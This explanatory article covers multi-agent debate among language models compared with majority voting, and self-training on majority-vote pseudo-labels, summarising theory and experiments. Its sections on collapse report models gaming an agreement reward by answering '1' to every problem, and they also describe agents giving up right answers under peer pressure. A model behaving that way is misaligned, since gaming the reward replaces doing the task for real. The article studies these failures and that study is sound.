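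### A round of debate

Suppose five agents, all copies of one model, work out 4 + 3 × 6 + 2 − 8 ÷ 4. Three get the correct answer, 22, and the other two work from left to right and get 9. A program then sends each agent a new prompt with the question, its own response and the other four. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prompted each agent to treat the other opinions as "additional advice" and revise its own.

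In each round, all five agents reply at the same time. The program runs a fixed number of rounds and takes a majority vote on the last answers. An agent that answered 9 may read another's working, notice that multiplication comes first and change to 22, but an agent that answered 22 may also change to 9. Unless an agent can use a tool such as a calculator, the discussion is a closed chain.

This is the decentralised form of debate. In a sparse debate, each agent reads only some of the others, and in a centralised one, a single agent reads all the responses and writes the next answer. (In AI safety research, "debate" can also mean two models arguing opposite sides in front of a judge.)

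### Why counting answers adds nothing on average

Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a list of weights, one for each possible answer. If an agent gives the answer 22 a weight of 3 and the answer 9 a weight of 2, its belief in 22 is 3/5. The total weight, here 5, represents how firmly the agent holds that belief.

To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a *Dirichlet distribution* with these weights, then uses those probabilities to pick an answer. This distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities that add up to one. The probability of answering 22 varies widely around 0.6 between draws when the weights are 3 and 2, but is almost always close to 0.6 when they are 300 and 200. Its average over many draws is 0.6 in both cases.

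After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself. Three answers of 22 and two of 9 would change its weights to 6 and 4. More generally, let *p* be the agent's belief in the right answer, *S* its total weight and *n* the number of answers it reads. The right answer has weight *pS*. If the agents it reads have the same belief as it does on average, it expects to read *np* right answers. Its expected new belief is then

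(*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. Choi and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever the condition about average beliefs holds. That condition holds, for example, when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when agents are arranged in a ring and each reads only its neighbours.

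This is closely related to *Pólya's urn*. Put three balls marked "right" and two marked "wrong" in an urn. Draw one at random, then return it with another ball of the same kind. The share of right balls rises to 4/6 with probability 0.6 and falls to 3/6 with probability 0.4, so the expected share is still 0.6. This remains true after any number of draws. But no single urn has to stay near 0.6. The first few draws can change the share a lot, while later ones hardly matter, so each urn settles at its own value. In 31% of runs, that value is below one half. (A debate adds all five answers at once, which makes the results somewhat less spread out but leaves the average the same.)

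The martingale result is about one agent's belief, but a debate usually ends with a vote, and discussion can change how often the majority is right. If five agents each draw once from the original urn, putting the ball back each time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they draw from an urn that has already settled, that falls to 64%. Each draw still has a 60% chance of being right, but the errors are now correlated because they all depend on the same earlier draws. With a very large number of voters, the majority would almost always be right before the discussion and right only 69% of the time after it. If the urn starts with two right balls and three wrong ones, discussion instead improves the five-agent vote from 32% to 36%.

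The agents also become more certain. An agent that starts with a total weight of 5 and reads five answers in each of five rounds ends with a total weight of 30, without learning anything new about the sum. The update counts every answer as new evidence, although all the answers came from the same initial belief.

Another theorem in the paper concerns voting without debate. Suppose there are *K* possible answers, the right one is the most probable, and its probability exceeds that of the next by Δ. With *N* independent agents, where *N* is greater than *K*/Δ², the most frequent answer is right with probability at least

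1 − exp(−*N* (Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²).

This bound approaches 1 as *N* grows. But with four options and a margin of 0.2, the formula applies only when there are more than 100 agents, so it does not explain why a vote among five agents does well.

The main weakness of the martingale model is that its agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. An agent that answered 9 gives the same weight to another agent's answer of 22 whether or not the other agent explained the order of operations. The theorem therefore shows that exchanging answers adds no accuracy on average, but it doesn't cover exchanging reasons.

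### Voting with and without debate

Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy for groups of five agents.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Decentralised debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
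| Decentralised debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Centralised debate, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

Voting immediately was the best method on average for both models, and longer decentralised debates did worse than shorter ones. But Qwen's result depends on two of the seven sets. On arithmetic expressions, its vote was right 99% of the time, against 76% after two rounds of debate. On school word problems, the figures were 94% and 89%. On the other five sets, debate averaged slightly higher, at 70.3% against 69.1% for the vote. Llama's vote stayed ahead on those five sets, but by only about 1.4 points.

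Choi and colleagues also checked whether the accuracy of individual agents stayed constant from round to round, as the theory predicts. Qwen's accuracy was nearly constant on most question sets from the first to the fifth round listed, but it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. These figures seem to leave out the first exchange. Qwen answered 81% of the arithmetic questions correctly on its own, but only 54% in the first round listed. The martingale model does not predict such a large loss. The limit of 512 tokens per response may have contributed, if agents ran out of space after discussing the other answers.

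With stronger models, the scores with and without debate were closer. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on the word problems and two rounds of debate scored 94.0%. On four sets of questions, the scores of three GPT-4 agents with and without debate differed by at most about 1.5 points.

Part of the advantage that earlier researchers found for debate may have come from how they extracted the final answers. When Choi and colleagues used an older method to extract Qwen's answers to the word problems, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The older method had apparently marked many correct answers wrong because it could not find them in the text.

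In a further experiment, the program kept any right answer as soon as an agent gave it. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to 83%, but the program needed the answer key, so the improvement came from an external signal. Another version let agents keep any answer that matched the majority. This needed no answer key and raised the average to 75%, still below the simple vote.

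### When discussion makes answers worse

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested groups of three agents in ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points, and in seven on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, six groups improved and four got worse.

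Many of these changes are small compared with the standard errors of about two points. The CommonsenseQA result is still fairly convincing because every group moved in the same direction, although the groups shared models and so were not independent tests.

Weaker agents sometimes lowered a group's accuracy considerably. A group of three Llama agents lost between 3 and 5 points on each test, while a group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost between 6 and 9. But mixing strong and weak models did not always hurt. A group with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K.

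Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A group that starts mostly right has more right answers to lose, so this alone does not show that agents prefer wrong arguments. More tellingly, agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Promising agents a reward only for correct answers did not reduce these changes.

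Agents in a debate read other agents' answers and also get another chance to think. To separate these effects, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran groups of ten copies of the same model for three rounds. Agents read the others' answers and reasoning in one condition, only their own previous answer in another, and reasoning about unrelated problems in a third. Every condition ended with a vote.

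| Model and type of question | Read own answer only | Read others' answers | Read unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 61.0% | 58.8% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 48.3% | 20.7% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 41.0% | 39.3% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic subjects | 66.7% | 60.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, academic subjects | 65.3% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
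| Llama-3.1-8B, academic subjects | 47.7% | 45.0% | 43.7% |

In every row, agents did better when they reviewed only their own answers than when they debated, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as three rounds of self-review. An immediate vote would have used fewer tokens than either.

Reading others' answers could raise agreement while lowering accuracy. On the academic questions, an average of 90% of Qwen agents gave the group's most common answer after debate, compared with 82% after reviewing their own answers. Yet the debating groups were six points less accurate. With Ministral on the mathematics questions, however, debate lowered both agreement and accuracy, and agents abandoned right answers 70% of the time.

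Some details of the set-up may have made debate perform worse than it could. The program cut each agent's reasoning to 140 tokens before showing it to the others, which may have removed the steps they needed to check. It also put the most confident answers first, even though the models were badly overconfident.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also argue that voting discarded correct knowledge. For example, on 81% of the academic questions, at least one of ten Ministral agents gave the right answer, but the group's final answer was right on only 62%. That gap is weak evidence of lost knowledge because the questions were multiple choice. With four options, at least one of ten agents guessing at random would be right 94% of the time.

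Longer discussions can also move away from the question, a failure that Becker and colleagues (2025) call *problem drift* in *Stay Focused*. For instance, agents asked for a one-sentence summary might spend several turns improving its style and end with a paragraph that no longer meets the request. Human experts who read debates that had drifted found that common causes included a lack of progress, poor feedback and unclear statements. Voting on the agents' first answers avoids this problem because each agent has just read the original task.

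### Groups that start mostly wrong

*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) studied how a group's final consensus depends on the number of agents that are right at the start. The groups answered multiple-choice questions from ARC, a school science test, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, groups that started mostly right reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run, compared with at most 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. The difference was even larger on ARC. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents did not help, and mixed groups scored below their best member.

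This pattern does not match a martingale. If beliefs were a martingale and every group ended in full agreement, a group that started with a quarter of its agents correct would end up correct a quarter of the time. In Hu's groups, the larger side did better than its starting share would predict. This kind of process raises accuracy on easy questions and lowers it on hard ones. The two effects could cancel out in the average over a whole test, so a flat average does not show that discussion had no effect on individual questions.

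On the hard questions, discussion may lose little accuracy compared with an immediate vote, which would also get most of them wrong. But the first answers would have shown some disagreement. After discussion, the group gives a wrong answer with little sign of doubt, much like the false consensus that can form in pipelines of agents.

Software that blocks harmful changes of answer and allows helpful ones would need to determine whether the agent's earlier answer was right, which is the original problem. Hu points out that a change is harmful exactly when that earlier answer was right. The software could use signs of the model's confidence, such as the probabilities it gave to its answer. Across six families of models, the best such signals would rank a right answer above a wrong one between 64% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Beyond 32 billion weights, larger Qwen2.5 models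 did not do clearly better.

Hu also altered the models' internal activations to make them rely more on their own answers. Within the useful range, this changed how often they revised an answer but had little effect on whether they kept the right ones. Showing agents a divided panel worked better. They gave up right answers about 2.2 times as often when the panel was unanimously wrong as when it was divided.

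In Hu's basic procedure, agents learned how many others had chosen an answer but saw no arguments. The experiments therefore test social pressure and do not show whether a good argument would help an agent decide. Hu recommends giving the group outside information, for example from a search or a checking program, before agents revise. This recommendation follows from the reasoning, but the experiments did not test it.

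### How debate can add accuracy

For debate to improve beliefs on average, at least one assumption behind the martingale has to fail in a useful direction. The most direct way is for agents to judge arguments instead of counting answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add such a judgement to the model of Choi and colleagues. After reading the other answers, an agent adds some extra weight according to its own assessment of them. Its expected new belief in the right answer is then

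*p* + *δ* / (*S* + *C*),

where *C* is all the weight it adds in that round. The quantity *δ* is the extra weight its assessment gives to the right answer, beyond the amount it would give by simply following its existing belief.

For example, suppose *p* is 0.6 and *S* is 5, and the agent reads five answers. Its own assessment adds a weight of 1, of which 0.8 goes to the right answer. Then *δ* is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, *C* is 6, and the expected belief rises by 0.2/11, or about 0.018. The next round starts with a total weight of 11, so the same *δ* raises the expected belief by only about 0.012, and the gain keeps shrinking in later rounds. The agents' answers also become more alike, which lowers the effective number of independent opinions in the final vote. These two effects could explain why accuracy in most of Liu and colleagues' tests rose in the early rounds and then fell.

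To make *δ* larger, they trained a model to solve mathematics problems and then to choose between two of its own solutions. A program rewarded it for correct final answers. They compared this debate training with ordinary training on the same kind of problem by running groups of five agents on four mathematics tests. With ordinary training, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 54.2% by voting and 53.6% after one round of debate. With debate training, it averaged 56.7% by voting and 61.6% after one round of debate.

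So a round of debate can add nearly five points to a vote. However, the correct answers used in training were an external signal, even though the debates themselves were closed. Three of the four tests are also short competition exams with 30 or 40 problems. Voting improved further with more samples. With the same trained model, a vote over 32 answers per problem on those three tests, and four on the other, averaged 65.0%, so it is unclear whether debate is a better use of computation than collecting more votes.

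Another approach is for agents to give more weight to confident answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) that this raises expected belief in the right answer if confident answers are more likely to be right. In the urn, suppose drawing a right ball adds 1.2 right balls and drawing a wrong ball adds 0.8 wrong balls. After one draw, the expected share of right balls is about 0.613 instead of 0.6.

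The rule moves agents toward a wrong answer when they are more confident in it than in the right one. Confidence may be a good guide to accuracy over a whole test but still mislead on questions where the models share a misconception. Zhu and colleagues also had to train agents, using known answers, to state their confidence more accurately and to use the confidence of others.

They also tried starting debates with more varied answers. A program collected ten answers and chose five with as many different conclusions as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one starting answer was right from 79% to 91%. This method changes only the starting answers and keeps the martingale assumption. If agents only count answers, the selection can make the start worse. For example, if eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the program picks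 three right answers and both wrong ones, so the share of right answers falls from 80% to 60%. The proof that variety helps assumes that more distinct answers never lower the chance of success, which is plausible only if agents can recognise a right answer.

The table averages Zhu and colleagues' results over their six main tests. The groups had five agents.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
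|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained use of confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both changes | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Both changes helped, and together they beat the vote by about two points. Part of that gain may come from training rather than discussion, because the comparison includes a vote among the original models but not among the trained ones. Starting from varied answers needed no training, but it beat the vote by at most one point.

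Another theory assumes that some answers carry stronger evidence than others. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes this result by Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), who did not write *One Axis, No Brake*. In the theory, each agent infers which underlying idea best explains the responses it has read. If at least one response fits the true idea better than any alternative, reading it raises the expected accuracy of the next round. Under further conditions, debate then beats a majority vote.

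In the arithmetic example, a clear explanation of the order of operations could be such a response. It would add a vote for 22 and also show why 9 is wrong. But the theory assumes that responses are independent once the underlying idea is fixed, which is often untrue of copies of one model. A persuasive wrong explanation could also move the agents toward a wrong answer in the same way.

Yoa and colleagues use debate only when it seems likely to help. One agent answers first, and the program stops there if that agent gave high probabilities to the words of its answer. Otherwise, a second agent looks for faults, the first agent revises, and other agents may then offer support. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 74.8% with ordinary debate, 86.4% with a vote among seven answers and 87.2% with selective debate. Selective debate used about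 1,100 tokens per problem, compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for ordinary debate.

The saving is large, but the gain over the vote is only four problems out of 500. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored higher on a separate set containing only the hardest kind of problem (79.8%) than on MATH-500 (73.0%), so something other than mathematical ability, perhaps the marking, may have affected the results. On that harder set, ordinary debate scored 86.4% and the vote 84.7%, one of the few cases here where untrained agents gained from ordinary debate.

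These experiments mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. Stronger models are probably better at assessing arguments, so debate could improve their accuracy more. But they are also more likely to be right at the start, which leaves less room for improvement.

### When there is no right answer

Groups of agents may also have to make choices that the facts do not settle, such as what to name a project or which of two equally good file formats to use. These choices are neither accurate nor inaccurate, but agreement can still make it look as though the group had good reasons for its choice.

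Researchers use a *naming game* to study how agents come to agree. In each turn, two agents choose a name without consulting each other and earn points if their choices match. They remember some of their earlier turns but do not see the whole group's choices. If one name happens to come up more often at first, agents that remember it become more likely to use it again, so the group can settle on a name that no agent preferred at the start. A 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML calls this *memetic drift*, by analogy with genetic drift, in which chance alone can make a gene more common.

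A simplified calculation shows how chance and a small shared bias interact. Suppose half of a group of *N* agents use name A and half use name B. At each step, one agent changes its choice. The change favours A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49, and the process stops when everyone agrees. The chance that the group settles on A is

1 / (1 + (0.49/0.51)^(*N*/2)).

The same formula gives the chance of success when a vote needs a fixed lead. A wins 55% of the time with 10 agents, 88% with 100, and almost always with 1,000. A preference too small to notice in a single agent can therefore decide the outcome in a large group. With no bias, each name would win half the time, whatever the group's size.

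In a PNAS paper on group size, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that interaction among language-model agents could strengthen a model's existing preference, create a new one or override the one it had. The effect of group size differed between models and did not always follow a simple trend. In large enough groups, the outcome could be predicted from how individual agents responded to what they had seen. Testing one agent or one small group may therefore poorly predict what a large group of the same agents will choose.

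Running the discussion several times from the beginning can help identify a choice made by chance, because such a choice will differ between runs. If every run ends with the same choice, the agents may have a good reason for it or may share a bias, and their agreement alone does not show which. Changing irrelevant details, such as the order of the options, can expose some biases.

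## Training a model to agree with itself

Taking a majority vote requires sampling many answers to every question. Training can make a single answer nearly as good as the vote if the model is rewarded whenever its answer matches the majority of its own samples. Small open models trained this way on mathematics improved quickly, and in some tests they improved as much as models trained on correct answers. In longer runs their accuracy usually fell again, and one model eventually gave the same answer to every problem.

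### The vote as a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. For mathematics, the program usually compares each final answer with a known correct one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the known answer with a vote. Each training step has four parts:

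1. Take 16 problems and sample 32 solutions to each from the current model.
2. For each problem, find the most common final answer. This is the *pseudo-label*, which the program treats as correct.
3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 otherwise.
4. Change the weights to make the rewarded solutions more probable, then start again with the new model.

The size of the change depends on how each solution's reward compares with the average for the same problem. Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions end in 14, so the average reward is 20/32 = 0.625. In the simplest version, each solution's weight in the update is its reward minus the average, which is +0.375 for those 20 solutions and −0.625 for the other 12. If all 32 end in 14, every reward equals the average, so the problem has no effect on the model.

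People wrote the problems, so the chain is not completely closed. But nothing in the loop compares the model's usual answer to a problem with anything outside the model, even when that answer is wrong.

### What repeated updates do to one problem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated where this kind of training leads. Their starting point is an update that maximises

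expected reward − *β* × (distance from the current model).

The distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and *β* sets how strongly the update penalises it. Let *π*(*y*) be the current probability of solution *y*, and *r*(*y*) its reward. The best new distribution is

*π*\*(*y*) = *π*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. This is because the quantity to maximise equals *β* log *Z* minus *β* times the divergence between the new distribution and *π*\*, and that divergence is zero only when the two are identical.

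Every solution with the majority answer has a reward of 1, so the update multiplies its probability by *k* = e^(1/*β*) before rescaling. All other solutions keep their relative probabilities. If the majority answer has a total share of *p*, its new share is

*p* *k* / (*p* *k* + 1 − *p*).

With *β* = 1, a share of 0.40 becomes 0.64 after one such update, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. The formula does not take into account whether the answer is true. If the 0.40 belongs to a wrong answer and the right one starts at 0.35, the right answer's share falls to 0.21, 0.10 and 0.04 over the same three updates. He and colleagues call this process *sharpening*, and they prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1 if the same answer wins every vote.

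Real training moves only part of the way to the optimum at each step, so sharpening takes longer than this. The calculation also measures distance from the latest model, so nothing pulls the model back towards its original state. If the penalty applied to distance from the original model instead, the share in the example would stop at 0.64, but only with a strong penalty. Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, for which *k* is e¹⁰⁰⁰ and the majority answer's share still reaches almost 1.

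The theorem implies a limit on what a model can gain on its training problems. The model ends up always giving the answer that won the first vote, so its accuracy moves from that of a single sample to that of a majority vote, which in mathematics is usually an improvement. The theorem does not predict a later collapse, because a model that followed it exactly would reach the accuracy of its first votes and stay there.

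He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time. These runs rewarded solutions to which the model itself assigned a high probability, rather than using votes. This should sharpen its preferences in a similar way. In two cases the model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right, and in one from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model only became more certain of an answer that was already right or wrong.

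### The rise and the fall

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. With each collection, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. On two of the collections, training on voted labels worked about as well as training on correct answers.

The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,000 problems and is harder. The model trained on votes at first kept pace with the one trained on correct answers, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Its peak was about three quarters of the final accuracy of the model trained on correct answers, which was still improving slowly. Accuracy also collapsed on the easier MATH collection when training on votes continued for more than two passes through the problems.

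Agreement rose sharply as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every problem with meaningless text and the number 1. Its whole response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

A model that answers 1 to every problem in every sample earns the maximum reward because every vote is unanimous. Models can increase agreement by solving problems more reliably or by ignoring them. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that ignoring them is easier to learn when the problems are hard.

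He et al. saw the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They varied the randomness of sampling, the number of answers per vote, the strength of the penalty and the number of problems per update, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even a run that combined the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. They also tried four rewards based on the model's confidence instead of votes. One led to very short answers and two to repetitive text.

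They conclude that collapse is inevitable, but in their own experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of a single competition. Their explanation is that the model's answers to each problem in a small set soon all agree, after which the weights hardly change. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ.

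The starting model matters too. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found lasting gains from majority-vote rewards only with Qwen2.5-Math, a model trained on a large amount of extra mathematics. The more general Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed towards a single output after 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B learned from votes only after the researchers trained it on worked solutions with correct final answers, and it learned more when they had also trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

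### When the model also writes the problems

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the human-written problems as well. Their system starts with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. If *a* is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 |*a* − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for writing many similar problems. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. A program keeps the problems on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, the Solver trains on the voted answers, and the cycle repeats. Apart from the original model and a few fixed instructions, nothing enters from outside.

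Three rounds of training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics tests by about seven points, but the pseudo-labels became less accurate. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The problems also became harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's problems correctly, but only 47% of those from the third.

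The Challenger's reward probably contributes to the decline in label quality, because it favours problems on which the vote is close. An ambiguous problem can also split the Solver's answers, and it then receives the same reward as a hard but well-posed one.

Label errors do not fully explain when performance starts to fall. In a separate check with Google's Gemini as the judge, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right. The model with 4 billion weights improved until the third round, when 49% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety also contributes.

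A 15-round run that Wang and colleagues describe as R-Zero supports this, because accuracy fell after round 4 even though a program checked the answers against known correct ones. The model chose the wrong answer more often and also lost ways to reach the right one. Between the peak and round 15, the chance that at least one of eight solutions was right fell from 75% to 56%, and the average number of different correct solution paths per problem from 2.6 to 1.4.

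Accuracy also rose and then fell in five other self-training methods that Wang and colleagues ran for 15 rounds. To decide when to stop, they trained a very small language model on the text from each round and measured how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict. A small difference means that the next round's text contains little new. Stopping once the difference had been below a tenth of its first value for two consecutive rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule. This was within one percentage point of the accuracy at the best possible stopping time, and the rule does not require knowing the correct answers.

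### How wrong labels can cancel out

The sharpening calculation treats each problem separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that sharing weights makes many wrong labels nearly harmless. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 256 problems per step and compared two updates calculated from the same solutions, one using voted labels and the other true ones.

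An update is a list of changes to the weights, so it has a length and a direction. The update from votes can be written as

*G*(vote) = (1 − *s*) *G*(true) + *E*,

where *E* is the part at right angles to the true-label update. The number *s* is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the true-label update that voting fails to deliver. The *misdirection* is the length of *E* divided by the length of *G*(true). Shrinkage only makes the step shorter, much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection moves the model somewhere else.

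Each problem in a batch contributes to the weight update. A hundred contributions in the same direction add up to a hundred times the length of one, but a hundred in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times that length, because they partly cancel. If correct labels tend to push the weights in a common direction while wrong labels push them in unrelated directions, the errors matter less as the batch grows.

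To make this exact, let *B* be the number of problems in a batch and *ε* the share with a wrong label. Let *c* be the average alignment between the true-label contributions of two problems, and *d* the average alignment between two errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. If errors and true contributions have the same typical length, then

misdirection² = *ε* (1 + (*εB* − 1) *d*) / (1 + (*B* − 1) *c*).

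Suppose 30% of labels are wrong and *c* is 0.02, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured on problems with a correct majority. If the errors are unrelated, the misdirection is 0.22 with a batch of 256 problems and 0.08 with 2,560. If the errors are as aligned as the true contributions, it is 0.35 and 0.31 for the same batch sizes, and no batch size can bring it below 0.30. The measured alignment between voting errors was below 0.001, about the same as for random rewards.

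Random mistakes in the rewards have an even simpler effect. Suppose a program flips each true reward, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, with probability *ε*. The expected reward is then

(1 − 2*ε*) *r* + *ε*.

The constant *ε* cancels when the training program subtracts the average reward. The expected update keeps its original direction but is 1 − 2*ε* times as long, so flipping 30% of rewards shortens it to 40% of its original length.

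Wilson and colleagues tested this on solutions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They compared randomly flipping the correctness labels with a rule that marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest wrong solutions as right. The table gives the cosine of the angle between each resulting update and the update from the true labels, corrected for sampling noise. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

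| How the program chose which rewards to flip | About 10% flipped | About 20% flipped | About 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| By the length of the solution | 0.77 | 0.29 | −0.13 |

Two training signals had the same proportion of errors, but one pointed the right way and the other pointed partly backwards. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these solutions, and its cosine was also 1.00. The estimate was 1, within the margin of error, on all five models the researchers tested.

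Random flips are an easier test than real voting errors because they partly cancel even within one problem, whereas a wrong pseudo-label rewards every solution that shares the same mistake. The direct measurements of voting errors are therefore stronger evidence. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems in the comparison, yet the researchers estimated that the combined update made correct solutions more likely on 82% of those 76. With 64 or more problems in a batch, a problem's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem.

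An experiment by He and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and trained the model using its majority answers as labels. After 100 steps none of the labels were right, but the model's scores on two sets of competition problems still improved. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately could not have produced that gain.

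When Wilson and colleagues compared voted and true labels, they excluded problems for which none of the solutions was right, because true labels produce no update in these cases. A vote, however, can still reward the most common mistake. When the researchers included these problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated average direction hardly changed, but misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

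### Why true labels still finish ahead

After 20 steps, the model trained on true labels was more accurate than the one trained on votes. The table gives the improvement over the original model on MATH-500.

| Measure | Trained on votes | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | +23.7 points | +26.2 points |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers | +2.6 points | +9.9 points |

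Training on votes brought single answers much closer to the majority answer but barely improved the majority answer, as expected from sharpening. The small gain still seems real. Of the 66 hardest problems on which the original model's majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority by step 20, about three times the rate expected from sampling the answers again. Only 3 of the 68 that began with a correct majority had a wrong one by then.

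Some of the gain in single answers probably came from formatting. In the true-label run, the program could find a final answer in 67% of solutions at the start and 84% by step 8. A missing answer counts as wrong when the program scores single answers, but it doesn't count in the vote. Learning to present the answer correctly therefore improves the single-answer score much more than the vote's score. It also earns more reward under either kind of label, which may partly explain why the two updates point the same way.

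It is less clear why two runs with such similar updates end up in different places. Errors that nearly cancel within a batch may still accumulate across steps. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for the true-label updates. The accumulated error grew slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap, so noise within each batch is unlikely to be the main cause. True labels also give the model information it did not have, which votes cannot do because of the data processing inequality.

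In earlier results that Wilson and colleagues collected, training on votes achieved anywhere from 55% to 100% of the gain from training on true labels. This range excludes a method that trained on the test questions.

### How errors come to share a direction

The sharpening and cancellation accounts can both be true early in training, because sharpening describes a single problem over many updates and cancellation describes many problems within one update. The collapse on DAPO is a complete failure of cancellation, since a model that answers 1 to everything makes the same error on every problem.

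Such an error could start small. On a hard problem, the right answer may appear in 4% of samples while most of the wrong answers differ from one another. If the model gives "1" as a fallback answer in 6% of its samples, whatever the problem, "1" can win the vote on many hard problems at once. Training on those votes makes the fallback more common, so it wins more votes in the next batch. Problems that the model already answers unanimously do little to stop this, because they contribute nothing to the update.

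This explanation is plausible but untested, because Wilson and colleagues' training runs ended after only 26 steps. With 256 problems per step, their model had seen about as many problems as Shafayat and colleagues' model had at its peak, but its weights had changed only 52 times, compared with at least 400. After step 15, its choice of words became much more random. The model that collapsed on DAPO also produced nearly random text, so the increased randomness could be an early sign of the same failure. Measuring the alignment of errors throughout a run that collapses would help test the explanation.

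Experiments with fixed labels suggest that the feedback matters more than the number of wrong labels. Shafayat and colleagues had the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote once on every DAPO problem, then trained on those labels without updating them. Training was much more stable than with updated labels and reached a similar accuracy. With fixed labels, a model that answers 1 to everything earns a reward only on problems whose label was already 1.

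Keeping the labels fixed weakens the training update. At step 20 of Wilson and colleagues' run, the original model's majority votes were almost as accurate (33% correct) as the current model's (35%), but they delivered only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for the current model's.

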